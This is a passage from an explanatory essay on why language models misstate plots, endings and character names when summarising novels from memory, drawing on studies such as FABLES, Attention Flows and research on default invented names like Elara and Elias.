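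Cover copy affects the plot differently, because publishers write it to reveal the premise and withhold the outcome. If it is the only text about a novel in the training data, or if a user pastes it into the question, the model has to continue from a true beginning. It would get the botanist and the drowned schoolteacher right and take the rest from other mysteries that begin with a drowning. ChatGPT's answers to Craig Brown, in which only the spoilers were pure invention, fit this pattern. Such a summary is more misleading than one that is wrong throughout, because anyone who checks it against the back cover will find that they match.

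Language models can take characters as well as plots from an author's other books. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) describes an early language model's summary of *The Ballad of Songbirds and Snakes*, Suzanne Collins's prequel to her *Hunger Games* trilogy. A reader noticed that the summary mentioned characters from the trilogy who do not appear in the prequel. The researchers also gave the model a version of *Harry Potter* in which they had renamed many characters, including Voldemort, but the model still replaced "you-know-who" with "Voldemort".

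That model was far weaker than current ones, so the examples are dated. But it had the text of both books and still drew on what it had learned elsewhere. A model summarizing a book from its title alone has no text to counteract this. The error seems most likely with a standalone novel by a writer best known for one long series.

### Fifty famous books from memory

Coronado-Blázquez (2025), in *Evaluating book summaries from internal knowledge in Large Language Models*, asked six models to summarise 50 well-known books, from the *Iliad* to *A Game of Thrones*, from their titles alone, without web access. The models were Gemini 2.0, GPT-4o-mini and four small models with 7 to 14 billion weights: Llama 3.1, Mistral, Phi-4 and a reduced version of DeepSeek-R1. Each model summarised each book five times, for a total of 1,500 summaries. The instructions asked for a very detailed plot of the original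 book and ruled out film and television adaptations.

He compared the results with the summaries on SparkNotes, a study-guide website, using two automatic measures: ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases that two texts share, and BERTScore, which matches words by their meaning in context. He also had all six models score each summary from 1 to 10, without telling them which model had written it. A 1 meant no meaningful relationship to the SparkNotes version, a 5 meant the summary had about half of the core elements, and a 7 meant it had all the major events and characters but simplified the subplots.

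Most books averaged between 6 and 7, and *Pride and Prejudice* had the highest average, 7.46. The marks for a single book varied a lot, with standard deviations of roughly 20% to 30% of the average. He found no pattern by genre, period or length, so science fiction did no worse than Victorian novels. Which model did the writing mattered more: Gemini 2.0 averaged 7.9 and GPT-4o-mini 7.5, while Llama and Mistral averaged 5.9.

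BERTScore, by contrast, stayed between about 0.85 and 0.9 for every model, and neither it nor ROUGE correlated significantly with the judges' marks. Coronado-Blázquez reproduces judgments of summaries that scored almost the same on the automatic measures but received marks as different as 1 and 7. In the case of the botanist novel, "The inspector proves that the doctor drowned the teacher" and "the botanist proves that the vicar drowned the teacher" are similar because their corresponding words are identical or close in meaning. A plot assembled from genre conventions has the right sort of people doing the right sort of things, so it scores well on similarity measures. Unadjusted BERTScores also tend to be high even for unrelated English texts. Coronado-Blázquez's conclusion that the scores prove the models know enough for the task is therefore too generous.

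One of his settings may have favoured genre conventions. Temperature controls how strongly the software prefers likely tokens, and he set it to 0.4, fairly low, to keep the summaries factual. At that setting, the software raises each probability to the power of 1/0.4, or 2.5, and then rescales them. In the weak-memory case above, this would increase the policeman's lead over the botanist from about 1.9 to 1 to nearly 5 to 1. A low temperature keeps a model close to what it finds most probable, which improves accuracy if that is the truth but makes errors more likely if it is a convention. The effect seems to be small for famous books. In their later experiment with 25 classics, Fu and colleagues ran everything at both 0.4 and 0.9, and the judges found the summaries about equally complete.

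The marks are a rough guide at best, because the judges were language models and their marks differed widely. Mistral gave an average of 8.8, while Gemini and GPT-4o-mini both gave 5.4. Llama sometimes marked a summary down for copying Wikipedia word for word, although Coronado-Blázquez checked and found no copying. Marks this noisy could hide a real correlation with the automatic measures.

Summaries also lost marks for both invention and omission. Gemini gave GPT-4o-mini's summary of *Catch-22* a 7, mainly because it left things out, including the death of the airman Snowden. Llama's summary of *Brave New World* had a fabricated ending and got a 5. An average of 6 or 7 could therefore come from incomplete summaries, false ones or some of each, and it doesn't show what share of the events came from the genre.

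All 50 books are famous, and newer models have replaced all six models Coronado-Blázquez tested. Fu and colleagues, including Coronado-Blázquez, used stronger models but did not measure accuracy. They also did not retest the most striking failure he had found, because their experiment covered only books in the public domain.

### A time machine in *The Man in the High Castle*

Philip K. Dick's *The Man in the High Castle* is set in a United States that Germany and Japan have defeated and divided between them. In its summary of the novel, the small version of DeepSeek-R1 added a time machine invented by an amateur scientist called "Franklod Farnsworth". It named another character "Joe Levenstein" and described an ending about changeable history and multiple realities. It included Mr. Tagomi, a Japanese official in the novel, but changed his personality. Llama, as judge, gave the summary 1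 out of 10.

Coronado-Blázquez says the model was clearly drawing on Amazon's television series, not the book. Llama's output described the summary as a mix of elements from several science fiction stories. Both explanations are probably partly right. Characters in the series travel between parallel worlds, which fits the summary's ending. But neither the series nor the novel has an amateur inventor with a time machine. That detail looks like a genre convention, since science fiction often uses time travel to alter history.

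The judge also made mistakes. It criticized the summary for leaving out "the film" *The Grasshopper Lies Heavy*, which is a banned book in the novel and became film reels only in the series. It listed "Frank Childan" among the original characters, combining Dick's Robert Childan and Frank Frink. It also called the summary's ending unrelated to the real one, although the novel closes with the suggestion that the Allies actually won the war. The summary deserved a very low mark, but the judge seems to have confused the book with the adaptation, even though it had the SparkNotes summary and instructions to ignore everything else.

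Not every model failed on this novel. Its scores averaged 5.9 with a standard deviation of 2.7, compared with 7.3 and 1.2 for *To Kill a Mockingbird*, and some combinations of writer and judge produced almost perfect marks. The book is well documented, so the failure is probably due more to a small model's limited memory than to a shortage of text.

Coronado-Blázquez suggests that models store many facts in overlapping patterns of weights, and that plots blend when these patterns are not distinct enough. This is a conjecture, since he did not examine the weights, but it would explain why instructions to ignore adaptations don't always work. A model can follow them only if it has learned which events belong to which version. When a little-known novel has a popular adaptation, people who write about the story may nearly always describe the screen version, often without saying so.

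### When a famous work displaces an obscure one

In the mixture formula, a model produces a wrong detail because its memory of the right one is weak. Zhang and colleagues argue that a model can also do this when it has learned the right one. They call this knowledge overshadowing, in which more common knowledge displaces rarer knowledge that shares most of its context. A model should continue "Happy New" with "Year" and "Happy Groundhog" with "Day". If it continues "Happy Groundhog" with "Year", the common link between "Happy" and "Year" has outweighed the word "Groundhog".

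Their measure compares two probabilities:

R = HR / RR

RR is the probability that the model gives the common answer where it is correct ("Year" after "Happy New"). HR is the probability that it gives the same answer where the rarer one is correct ("Year" after "Happy Groundhog"). R is HR divided by RR, which adjusts for how well the model learned the common answer. If a model gives the common answer 80% of the time where it is correct and 40% of the time where it is wrong, R is 0.5.

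Zhang and colleagues found that R rises with the logarithm of three quantities. For popularity, the law is

R(P) = α log(P / P₀)

where P is the number of training examples of the common fact divided by the number for the rare one, and α and P₀ are constants fitted to the data. Every doubling of P adds the same amount to R, so going from 2:1 to 4:1 does as much damage as going from 50:1 to 100:1. The same form applies to L, which is the length of the whole context divided by the length of its distinctive part, and to S, the size of the model. A logarithm grows without limit and a probability can't exceed 1, so the law must break down somewhere beyond the range they tested.

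To establish the law, they trained models from scratch on sequences of random tokens, which let them set the ratios exactly. They varied P from 2:1 to 100:1 and L from 1:1 to 100:1. None of the sequences was false, so bad training data can't account for the errors. They then trained existing models further on made-up facts in ordinary English. In one set, five events had taken place in Dubai for each one in Istanbul, and the models tended to name Dubai whatever the event was. The law from the random tokens predicted the error rates in these tests with an average relative error of 8%.

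When researchers asked OLMo, a model whose training text is public, for outstanding female AI scientists, its list included two men, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio. The model met the broad condition (AI scientists) but ignored the narrower one (female), which its training text rarely combined with the first. A model may be doing something similar when it says the detective in a mystery novel is a policeman, when the character is actually a botanist.

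Surprisingly, larger models displaced rare facts more often than smaller ones. This doesn't mean that the newest chatbots are the worst at obscure novels, because Zhang and colleagues compared models of up to 13 billion weights on the same small sets of competing facts. Commercial models are usually larger and also learn from far more text, so they may know many rare facts that a small model never learned.

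None of these experiments involved fiction, but it is fairly clear how the idea would apply. Suppose an obscure novel is called *Murder on the Northern Express*. It shares four of its five words with Agatha Christie's *Murder on the Orient Express*, so if each word is one token, L is 5. There would be far more than 100 texts about Christie's novel for every text about the obscure one. A model might well give the Northern train a snowdrift, a stabbed passenger and a carriage full of guilty suspects, even if its training data included several accurate reviews of the obscure novel. If the user adds the name of its unfamiliar author, the distinctive part of the question grows from one word to three and L falls below 3. The law therefore predicts fewer errors of this type. When GPT-4 attributed Stuart Woods's *Choke* to Chuck Palahniuk, the titles were identical and only the year of publication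 distinguished the two books. A similar premise could cause the same kind of error even if the titles had nothing in common.

The mixture formula can also represent the influence of a famous similar work. In the botanist example, suppose the title strongly suggests one celebrated mystery in which the detective is a policeman. The probability of "policeman" in similar works then rises from 0.20 to, say, 0.80, and "policeman" becomes the more probable answer whenever w is below about 0.46, rather than 0.17. A model could therefore make more errors about a moderately documented novel that resembles a classic than about a more obscure one that doesn't.

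Whether the right answer can be recovered depends on which of the two explanations applies. Zhang and colleagues tested a method that hides one word of the question at a time to find the word the model is neglecting, then lowers the probability of answers the model would have given without that word. On questions about the dates of made-up events, this raised Llama 2's share of correct answers from 41.4% to 65.0% with no further training, so the right dates were evidently in the weights. No such method could help with a novel whose ending nobody ever described online.

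### People who retell stories from memory

People also make stories more conventional when they retell them. In experiments published in 1932, the psychologist Frederic Bartlett had English participants read "The War of the Ghosts", a Native American story whose conventions were unfamiliar to them, and reproduce it at intervals. According to the summary in *Familiar story structures possess an evolutionary edge in memory* (Alaoui-Soce and Tamir, 2026), the participants reordered events, added causes they felt were missing and left out what didn't fit. *Humans create more novelty than ChatGPT when asked to retell a story* (Breithaupt, Otenen and colleagues, 2024) reports that one of them turned the ghosts into a tribe called "Ghosts".

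In *Can Bartlett's repeated reproduction experiments be replicated?*, Bergman and Roediger (1999) tested people's recall after 15 minutes, after a week and, for those they could still reach, after six months. Over time, a larger share of what people recalled was distorted, and at long delays they added new material. Alaoui-Soce and Tamir found that people who retold a story on five successive days preserved its structure better when it resembled *Cinderella* than when it was equally coherent but unfamiliar.

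Bartlett's retellings are only partly like a summary written from a title alone. His participants had read the whole story and were forgetting it, whereas a model may never have had the text, and its weights don't change between one question and the next. Models and people also behave differently when both have the story. Breithaupt and colleagues passed short stories through chains of three retellings. In the human chains, 55% to 60% of the words and concepts were new at each step, whereas an early version of ChatGPT changed little after its first summary.

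A less famous experiment of Bartlett's is a closer match. Wagoner (2015), in *Qualitative Experiments in Psychology*, describes how Bartlett showed people simple designs for a quarter of a second or less and asked what they had seen. Many gave the design a name, which then affected what they drew. Someone who called one of the shapes a pick-axe gave it pointed prongs, and several people who called it an anchor drew a larger ring at the top. With so little information, they used the name to fill in the rest, much as a model uses the title of a novel it doesn't know. The comparison is imperfect because they had all glimpsed the design and chose the name based on what they saw.

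## Changed events, causes and endings

A summary can get the premise and most of the characters roughly right but be wrong about what happens, why, in what order or how it ends. For example, it may have the right detective, victim and village but the wrong ending. This is the kind of error to expect when a model partly knows a work, since a model that had learned nothing about a novel would rarely get the premise right.

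Most of the evidence comes from out-of-copyright novels with Wikipedia pages. Some comes from new novels that models summarised after being given the text. Nobody seems to have measured the error on obscure fiction.

### Five kinds of change

Suppose the vicar in the botanist novel drowned the schoolteacher because she caught him stealing from the church, and the botanist finds the pollen only after the inquest.

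An omission leaves out part of the plot, such as the pollen. All summaries leave things out, so an omission is an error only if it gives the reader a wrong idea of the plot. A reordering puts events in the wrong order, as when the botanist finds the pollen before the inquest. An altered cause gives the wrong reason for a correct event, such as the vicar killing the teacher out of jealousy. An altered rule changes how the story's magic, crime or technology works. For example, the pollen might show when the teacher died, instead of where as in the novel. A replaced ending gives the story a different outcome, such as the doctor's arrest for the murder.

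One of these errors often leads to another. A model that has learned nothing about the pollen can leave a gap without confabulating, or it can confabulate another clue for the botanist, such as a diary.

Researchers who check summaries against a text often use different categories. *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (2025) uses a prompt to have a model label each sentence in a summary of a novel excerpt. The labels cover sentences with no errors, additions that aren't in the text, wrong names or numbers, wrong relationships, and sentences with so many errors that they contradict the text. An altered cause would usually count as a wrong relationship and a replaced ending as an addition. But judging one sentence at a time can't reveal an omission and can easily miss a reordering, so a summary could mislead even if every sentence in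 it passes.

### Why endings may be less reliable than premises

Blurbs and most reviews withhold the ending, so all 40 online reviews of a mystery novel might describe its premise while only two name the murderer. If joint mentions matter as much for plots as they did for the short facts in Ni and colleagues' tests, models should be more reliable on a novel's opening than on its ending.

Models may be prone to getting causes wrong for a related reason. To learn why the vicar killed the teacher, a model needs text that connects the murder with the theft, and a reviewer who reveals the murderer may still leave out the motive. Twists should be even harder to get right, because authors write them to defy readers' expectations, so a guess based on the genre's usual plot will be wrong. Reviewers who avoid spoilers also often repeat the false version of events that comes before the twist.

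No study seems to have tested this hypothesis directly. Craig Brown's experience fits, since only the spoilers in ChatGPT's account of his novel were pure invention, but that is only one book. *NovelQA* (2024) suggests a similar mechanism, in which models are less likely to learn the details that films, fan works and reviews leave out, because these condensed versions spread more widely than the novel itself. However, that explanation is about minor characters and events, and a film normally includes an ending.

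*NovelQA* also shows that a model can recognise a plot point it can't produce itself. When GPT-4 answered questions about well-known novels from memory, it chose the right answer from four options 61% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. When it had to write the answer itself, it was right only 34% of the time. These results are dated, but summarising a novel from its title is more like writing an answer than choosing one.

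Endings may instead go wrong because they come last in the summary, after earlier errors have influenced the text. *How ChatGPT’s Hallucinations (Compared to Gemini’s) Impact Text Summarization with Literary Text* (2025) cites research on summaries of news and conversations in which invented content was more common towards the end. Those models had the source documents, so a shortage of spoilers can't explain the pattern. Asking a model for a novel's ending first would help to separate the two explanations. If the ending is still less accurate than the premise, its place in the summary is not the main problem.

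### 150 novels with and without the text

The best evidence on what a model loses without the text comes from *Attention Flows* (Hicke, Hamilton and colleagues, 2026). Nine models, ranging from Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion weights to Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT 5.4, each summarised 150 out-of-copyright novels four times. The novels all had plot summaries on Wikipedia and ranged from *Dracula* to Mary E. Wilkins's *The Jamesons*. Two prompts contained the whole novel, and two contained only the title and author. One prompt of each type also included Wikipedia's guidelines for plot summaries, but the guidelines made little difference to the results below.

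The researchers used another model, GPT-OSS 120b, to compare the resulting 5,400 summaries with the novels. They gave it a summary and one chapter at a time, and it marked every summary sentence that described at least one event in that chapter. Two human experts had matched the sentences for four novels by hand, and GPT-OSS scored 80 out of 100 against their matches on F1, which penalises both missed and false matches. Individual matches are therefore not very reliable, but averages over thousands of summaries should be more reliable.

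| | Wikipedia | Models with the text | Models with the title only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences per summary | 39 | 30–36 | 17 |
| Chapters that no sentence matches | 22% | 27% | 42% |
| Sentences that match no chapter | 9% | 5–7% | 23–24% |
| Agreement with the order of the chapters | 0.70 | 0.62–0.63 | 0.47–0.50 |
| Average position of matches (0 = start, 1 = end) | 0.54 | 0.56–0.57 | 0.53 |

The title-only summaries missed far more chapters, but they were about half as long, and a short summary can't cover as much. The shorter length may be a sign of missing knowledge, because all the prompts asked for "as many paragraphs as needed".

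The figures for order use Kendall's tau, which is 1 for a perfect match, 0 for no relationship and −1 for a complete reversal. Ignoring ties, the share of pairs in the right order is

share in order = (1 + tau) / 2

The models put about 81% of pairs in the novel's order when they had the text, compared with about 74% or 75% when they had only the title. Wikipedia's summaries reached 85%, falling short of 100% partly because a writer may group related events from different chapters. A lower score therefore doesn't always mean the summary has the sequence wrong.

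An unmatched sentence isn't always false. In the Wikipedia summaries, many gave background that the novel doesn't state, such as the year it takes place. A model's remark about a book's influence would also match no chapter. A matched sentence, meanwhile, can be partly false, because one correct event is enough for a match. "The botanist finds the pollen and accuses the doctor" could match the chapter about the pollen even if the accusation is invented. When Hicke and colleagues examined the unmatched sentences, they found that the smaller models tended to invent more without the text. The increase from 5–7% to 23–24% is therefore probably due largely to invention, but 23–24% is not the share of sentences that were false.

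The rate also varies widely between models. Across all four prompts, 27% of the sentences in summaries by Qwen 3.5 (9b), a model with 9 billion weights, matched no chapter, compared with 5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 6% for GPT 5.4. The models wrote half of these summaries from the title alone, so the title-only rate can be at most double the overall rate, or about 10% for Gemini and 12% for GPT. If Qwen's rate when given the text was a typical 6%, its title-only rate was about 48%.

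All of these figures probably understate the problem for obscure works. The researchers chose only novels with a plot summary on Wikipedia, where summaries normally include the ending. Obscure novels usually have no full retelling online. Models can also remember much less of books outside the best-known ones. *OWL* (2025), which tested whether models recognised passages from literature, reports high scores for titles such as *Of Mice and Men* but near-zero scores for some less prominent works.

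The last row of the table bears on the hypothesis about endings. If endings were much harder to remember than premises, fewer sentences about them would match, and the average match would move towards the start. It moved from 0.56–0.57 with the text to 0.53 without it, but Wikipedia's average is almost the same, at 0.54. The summaries written with the text seem to be the unusual ones, because they give more space to endings than people do. Title-only summaries therefore did not underrepresent the endings of these novels, but this is a poor test of the hypothesis because anyone can read those endings on Wikipedia.

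### Two title-only summaries of *Carmilla*

Hicke and colleagues reproduce all 36 of the models' summaries of *Carmilla*, Joseph Sheridan Le Fanu's 1872 novella. Its narrator, Laura, lives with her father in a castle in Styria, Austria. A beautiful stranger named Carmilla comes to stay, and Laura falls ill. Carmilla turns out to be a vampire, the long-dead Countess Mircalla Karnstein.

The table compares the summaries that Gemini 3.1 Pro and Llama 4 Scout each wrote from the title and author alone. Llama 4 Scout is a much weaker model that uses about 17 billion of its weights at a time.

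| | The novella | Llama 4 Scout | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carmilla's arrival | Her mother leaves her at the castle after a carriage accident | She seeks refuge after the accident, with no mother (omission) | Correct |
| News of Bertha's death | A letter from her uncle, General Spielsdorf, before Carmilla arrives | Bertha is Laura's governess and is alive (role swap) | The General brings it late in the story (reordering) |
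| How Carmilla is exposed | The General recognises her as his niece's killer | The governess catches her drinking Laura's blood (altered cause) | Correct |
| How the men find her tomb | Baron Vordenburg uses his ancestor's notes | The Baron and Laura's father chase her to it (altered cause) | The Baron helps to find it, with no mention of notes (omission) |
| How to destroy a vampire | A stake, beheading and burning | Only a stake through the heart works (altered rule) | Correct |
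| Ending | Laura never fully recovers | She recovers and the household rests easy (replaced ending) | Correct |

Llama's summary describes the premise well, including the castle, the father, the carriage accident, the close friendship and the mysterious illness. The serious errors begin with the discovery of what Carmilla is. In the novella, General Spielsdorf makes this discovery after his niece Bertha dies following a visit from a girl called Millarca. Llama's summary leaves him out and has a governess make the discovery instead, giving her the niece's name.

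Gemini's mistakes are much smaller. Its summary moves the news of Bertha's death, which matters somewhat because readers of the novella learn of it before Carmilla appears. The summary also has Carmilla's mother begging Laura's father to take Carmilla in, but in the novella he offers. It leaves out that the Baron's ancestor had loved Mircalla and hidden her grave, which is why people had to search for the tomb.

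Both summaries include the stake through the heart, which would be a reasonable guess for any vampire story. Gemini's also explains that "Millarca" is an anagram of "Mircalla", which is much better evidence of memory.

Other title-only summaries of the novella change the rules of its world more freely. In a second one by Llama, Carmilla avoids daylight and garlic, as vampires in fiction usually do, and dies by a "sacred dagger". In the novella, she goes for walks during the day, and garlic plays no part. In a summary by a 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.5, her carriage turns out to be a coffin designed for transport.

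The replaced endings vary too. In one, a mysterious stranger helps to kill Carmilla and peace returns to the village. In another, Laura marries a man named Mervyn Hesketh, and in a third she dies. Most of these endings are decisive, as expected of Gothic fiction, but models don't always resolve stories. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ANIMASK*, stopped 40 stories partway through and had six models play the characters from there. The most common outcome was a standstill, and only seven of 240 runs ended with a goal achieved. The comparison is loose because those models were acting out a story without a set plot, but it suggests that the neat endings in summaries come more from the genre than from a general tendency to resolve stories.

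### Errors made with the book supplied

Models also get plots wrong when they have the text. In *FABLES*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) gave five models, all now outdated, the text of 26 books and had them write 130 summaries. The books were published in 2023 or 2024, too recently for the models to have learned much about them, so they were as unfamiliar as obscure works would be. The researchers split the summaries into 3,158 claims, and people who had already read the books for pleasure judged each one.

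The readers rated 91% of Claude 3 Opus's claims as faithful to the book, about 78% for both GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, 72% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 69% for Mixtral, a model with freely available weights. Many of the remaining claims were partly right. Only 2% of Claude's were plainly unfaithful, compared with 11% of Mixtral's.

The researchers classified 205 of the unfaithful claims. About 39% concerned the state of a character or relationship, 32% concerned events and 11% concerned causes and effects. In one summary of R. F. Kuang's *Yellowface*, a dead writer's mother confronts the woman who sold her daughter's manuscript, which never happens in the novel. In a summary of another book, a woman's abusive former boyfriend becomes a murder suspect because the killings are so meticulous, but in the book he becomes a suspect because he abused her.

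These errors are usually less drastic than those in Llama's *Carmilla*. The people exist and most of the situation is right, but the model gets their connections wrong. Refuting about half of the unfaithful claims required indirect reasoning from the book, because no single passage contradicted them. Claude 3 Opus also did poorly at finding the false claims when given a whole book and one claim at a time, with an F1 score of 58 out of 100.

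The readers also complained about chronology in 33% of Claude's summaries and 62% of Mixtral's, and about missing information in at least half of every model's summaries. The method probably caused some of these problems. Mixtral and two other models received each book in pieces of about 2,000 tokens and then merged the partial summaries, whereas Claude and GPT-4 Turbo could take in most or all of a book at once. But those two gave the ending too much space at the expense of the beginning. Hicke and colleagues found the same tendency in newer models that were given the text.

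Later studies that supplied the text found similar results. *VeriTrail* (2025) re-created summaries of the same books with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, and found that 12% and 14% of their claims lacked full support. In the 2025 study that cites the research on news and conversations, GPT-4o summarised excerpts from Patrick White's novel *The Solid Mandala*. It made 12 kinds of mistake, including dropping qualifying phrases needed to understand the story. Gemini did markedly better on the same points, but the comparison covered only one novel.

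### How errors add up

If a summary makes n claims and each independently has a probability p of being right, then

P(all right) = pⁿ

If a summary makes 20 independent claims and each is 95% likely to be right, the chance that all of them are right is about 36%, even though only one is false on average. For an even chance, each claim would have to be about 96.6% likely to be right.

The results in *FABLES* let us check this formula. Claude 3 Opus made about 23 claims per summary, and 91% of its claims were faithful, so about 11% of its summaries should have been entirely faithful. The same calculation gives almost none for the other models, for a total of about three entirely faithful summaries. Kim, Chang and colleagues found five. The difference is too small to prove much, but we would expect more entirely faithful summaries than the formula predicts if errors cluster in certain summaries.

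Errors in a plot summary tend to cluster because events depend on one another. Suppose the 20 claims fall into four groups of five, covering the crime, the investigation, the motive and the ending, and each group has a 95% chance of being entirely right and is otherwise entirely wrong. The chance that the whole summary is right rises to 0.95⁴, or about 81%. The average number of false claims is still one, but any summary with an error now has at least five. Real summaries probably fall between these two cases. Llama's summary of *Carmilla* leaves out the General, which affects the discovery of the vampire, the search for her tomb and the identity of Bertha.

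## Invented characters and exchanged roles

The governess in Llama's summary of *Carmilla* has one real character's name and another's part in the plot. Models may also describe a character's actions correctly but give the character the wrong name, or add a person who is not in the work.

Nobody seems to have counted invented characters or exchanged roles in summaries of obscure fiction. The evidence comes from summaries of famous novels, a memory test on books of varying fame, and requests for models to invent people.

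### Four types of error

An invented character is a named person in a summary who has no counterpart in the work. A renamed character has a counterpart but the wrong name. A borrowed character comes from a different work, often a better-known one by the same author. A role swap gives a character from the work another character's actions, relationships or fate.

A reader can sort most cases by checking whether the name appears in the work and whether anyone in the work does what the summary describes.

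| | Someone in the work does this | Nobody in the work does this |
|---|---|---|
| The name is in the work | Correct, or a role swap if it was someone else | Altered event |
| The name is not in the work | Renamed character | Invented character, or a borrowed one if the name and role come from another work |

Suppose that in the novel, a botanist named Threlkeld solves the greenhouse murder and the vicar is the murderer. If a summary has "Dr Finch" solve the murder from the pollen, it has renamed Threlkeld. If Finch is a journalist who blackmails the vicar, the model has invented him, because the novel has no blackmailer. If Miss Marple solves the case, the model has borrowed her from Agatha Christie. If the novel's doctor drowns the schoolteacher, that is a role swap, because the murderer should be the vicar.

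The first question is easy to answer with a searchable copy of the book, though a missing name isn't always an error. Translators sometimes rename characters, so a summary that calls Harry Potter's potions teacher Rogue may be following the French edition. The second question requires judgment about how much two characters must have in common. In Coronado-Blázquez's experiment, when Llama evaluated the summary of *The Man in the High Castle*, it labeled the inventor Franklod Farnsworth a replacement for Childan, who sells antiques. The two do nothing similar, so Farnsworth is better classified as invented.

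To test whether a model borrowed a character's name, a reader can search for the name in the author's other books and in famous works of the same kind. A match is evidence of borrowing only if the name is distinctive. Many books have a Mary, but a Katniss in the summary would almost certainly come from *The Hunger Games*.

### Why names are easy to get wrong

A model can often guess part of a plot from the rest. A murder mystery needs a victim and a culprit, and the culprit usually has a motive. But the model can't infer from the plot that the detective is named Threlkeld. The setting narrows the choice a little, since an English village in the 1930s makes Harold more likely than Kaelen, but hundreds of names would still fit.

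The mixture formula, which averages a model's memory of a work with what it has learned about similar works, shows how much difference this makes. Suppose the strength of memory is only 0.1 and memory gives each correct detail a probability of 0.95. If the detective were a policeman and similar works made that occupation 20% likely, the model would get it right with a probability of 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.20, or about 28%. If one similar work in 10,000 has a detective called Threlkeld, the probability of the right name is 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.0001, or about 10%. The model could therefore plausibly guess the occupation without remembering it, but not the name.

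Nearly every review of a mystery names the detective, but hardly any name minor characters such as the postmistress, so a language model's summary could get the detective's name right and everyone else's wrong.

When a model doesn't remember a name, it could in principle pick any name at all. Chang and colleagues examined which names GPT-4 and ChatGPT actually gave when they failed the name cloze, the test in which a model supplies a name missing from a passage. These results date from 2023. The researchers took the tenth of the books that GPT-4 had memorised best and the tenth it had memorised worst. For each group they listed the names most strongly associated with those books, meaning names that occur in one of the books much more often than its share of the whole collection would predict. The two lists were the same length and had no names in common. They then looked at the models' wrong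 answers about other books and calculated

o = log(share of wrong answers on the memorised list / share on the unmemorised list)

A value of 0 would mean the models drew on both lists equally often. The result was 1.37 for GPT-4 and 1.34 for ChatGPT. The paper doesn't give the base of the logarithm, but if it is the natural logarithm, as is usual, wrong answers came from the memorised list nearly four times as often as from the other list. To see whether chance could explain this, the researchers shuffled the names between the lists at random and recalculated the value. The probability of a result this large was below 0.0001.

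Chang and colleagues plausibly conclude that information from memorised books leaks into other stories. But the best-memorised books include *Emma*, *Pride and Prejudice* and *Tom Sawyer*, whose characters have common English names, so the models may partly have produced names that are common everywhere. Shuffling the lists can't rule this out. The instructions also forced the models to guess, so the result shows which wrong names they tended to give, not how often they would give one if they were allowed not to answer.

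### The same names again and again

More recent studies have asked models to make up characters, which shows what names they produce when there is no right answer. *The Ghost Couple* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) tested nine versions of Claude, ten of GPT and one of Gemini. It used 30 prompts for a single fictional expert, such as a neuroscientist for a short story, and 30 for a pair.

Claude Sonnet 4, from May 2025, used the name Elena Vasquez in 66% of its answers to the single-character prompts. Gemini 2.5 Flash used Aris Thorne in 93%. The most common name in GPT's answers was Elara Voss, which reached 23% in one version. These figures are rough because each model gave only 30 answers, and the true rate for Sonnet 4 could easily be between about 50% and 80%.

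The eight other versions of Claude used the name Elena Vasquez in 6% to 30% of their answers, with no steady decline from one release to the next. Brzozowski and Chung take the overall fall as evidence that Anthropic, which makes Claude, deliberately suppressed the name. A change in the training data could have had the same effect.

They also argue that models choose some names as a set. Gemini paired Aris Thorne with Lena Petrova in 37% of its answers to the pair prompts, and Claude often paired Elena Vasquez with Marcus Chen. If a model chose the two names independently, the share of answers with both would be about the share with one multiplied by the share with the other. The last column below gives that product for the five versions of Claude that used the pair most.

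| Version | Elena Vasquez | Marcus Chen | Both | Both, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 60% | 30% | 23% | 18% |
| Opus 4 | 37% | 27% | 20% | 10% |
| Opus 4.1 | 23% | 20% | 13% | 5% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 20% | 10% | 10% | 2% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 27% | 23% | 10% | 6% |

For Sonnet 4, the version with the most striking figures, the excess is small enough to be chance. But across all nine versions, the pair appeared in about 26 of 270 answers, while independent choices would have produced about 13. So one name seems to make the other more likely, although some of the prompts may have suited both. In a plot summary, one stock name might lead to another in the same way, much as the word "Inspector" raises the chance of a sergeant.

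Most of these prompts asked for scientists, and other occupations have other default names. Brzozowski and Chung cite a test in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 named a software developer Marcus Chen all 100 times, while the surname Voss dominated among spaceship pilots. A model's default name for a detective or vicar could be different again.

These defaults aren't simply the most common names in novels. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) had four small current models write 20,000 stories in response to prompts as simple as "Write a story." Elias appeared in 26.5% of the stories, Mara in 16.7% and Elara in 13.1%. Per million words, Elias was about 900 times as frequent as in a collection of 2,700 contemporary books, and Elara hardly occurred in those books.

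Hamilton and Mimno looked for the source in OLMo 3's public training data. Its post-training data, which developers use to turn a text predictor into an assistant, included 78,958 stories. Only 3,053 of them contained any of the 11 words most typical of the generated stories, such as "Elias" and "lighthouse". The share rose from 3.0% in the first stage, where the model imitates example answers, to 8.0% in the next, which trains it on preferred answers, and 10.9% in the last, which rewards good answers. The researchers suspect that training steers models away from copyrighted characters and adult content and towards a small stock of safe stories, but they did not test this.

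This complicates the mixture formula. If a model only drew on similar works, its invented detectives would mostly have names that are common in detective novels. Post-training may instead have made it more likely to use names that few novelists choose.

Telling a model to avoid its favourites doesn't solve the problem. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, collected 44,782 stories from 20 models and model variants in four languages. They measured repetition as the probability that two characters picked at random from a model's stories share a name:

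SR = Σ cᵢ(cᵢ − 1) / N(N − 1)

Here cᵢ is the number of characters with a given name and N is the total number of named characters. With no special instructions, the average was 7.3%. When the researchers banned each model's 20 most-used names, those names nearly vanished, but new ones became common in their place. One version of Gemma, a Google model, used the name Hemlock 44 times. In English, the share of characters with a first name found in official records of real names fell from 52% to 20%.

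A fixed list of suspicious names will therefore soon be out of date for anyone using it to check a summary. Telling a model "don't use made-up names" would probably do little good either, because that doesn't give it the real ones.

### From made-up people to real books

In all these experiments, the models invented characters because the user had asked for fiction. When someone asks for the plot of an existing novel, the title, author and setting all influence the names. The claim that a model falls back on Elena Vasquez or Elias when it can't recall a real character is therefore an inference.

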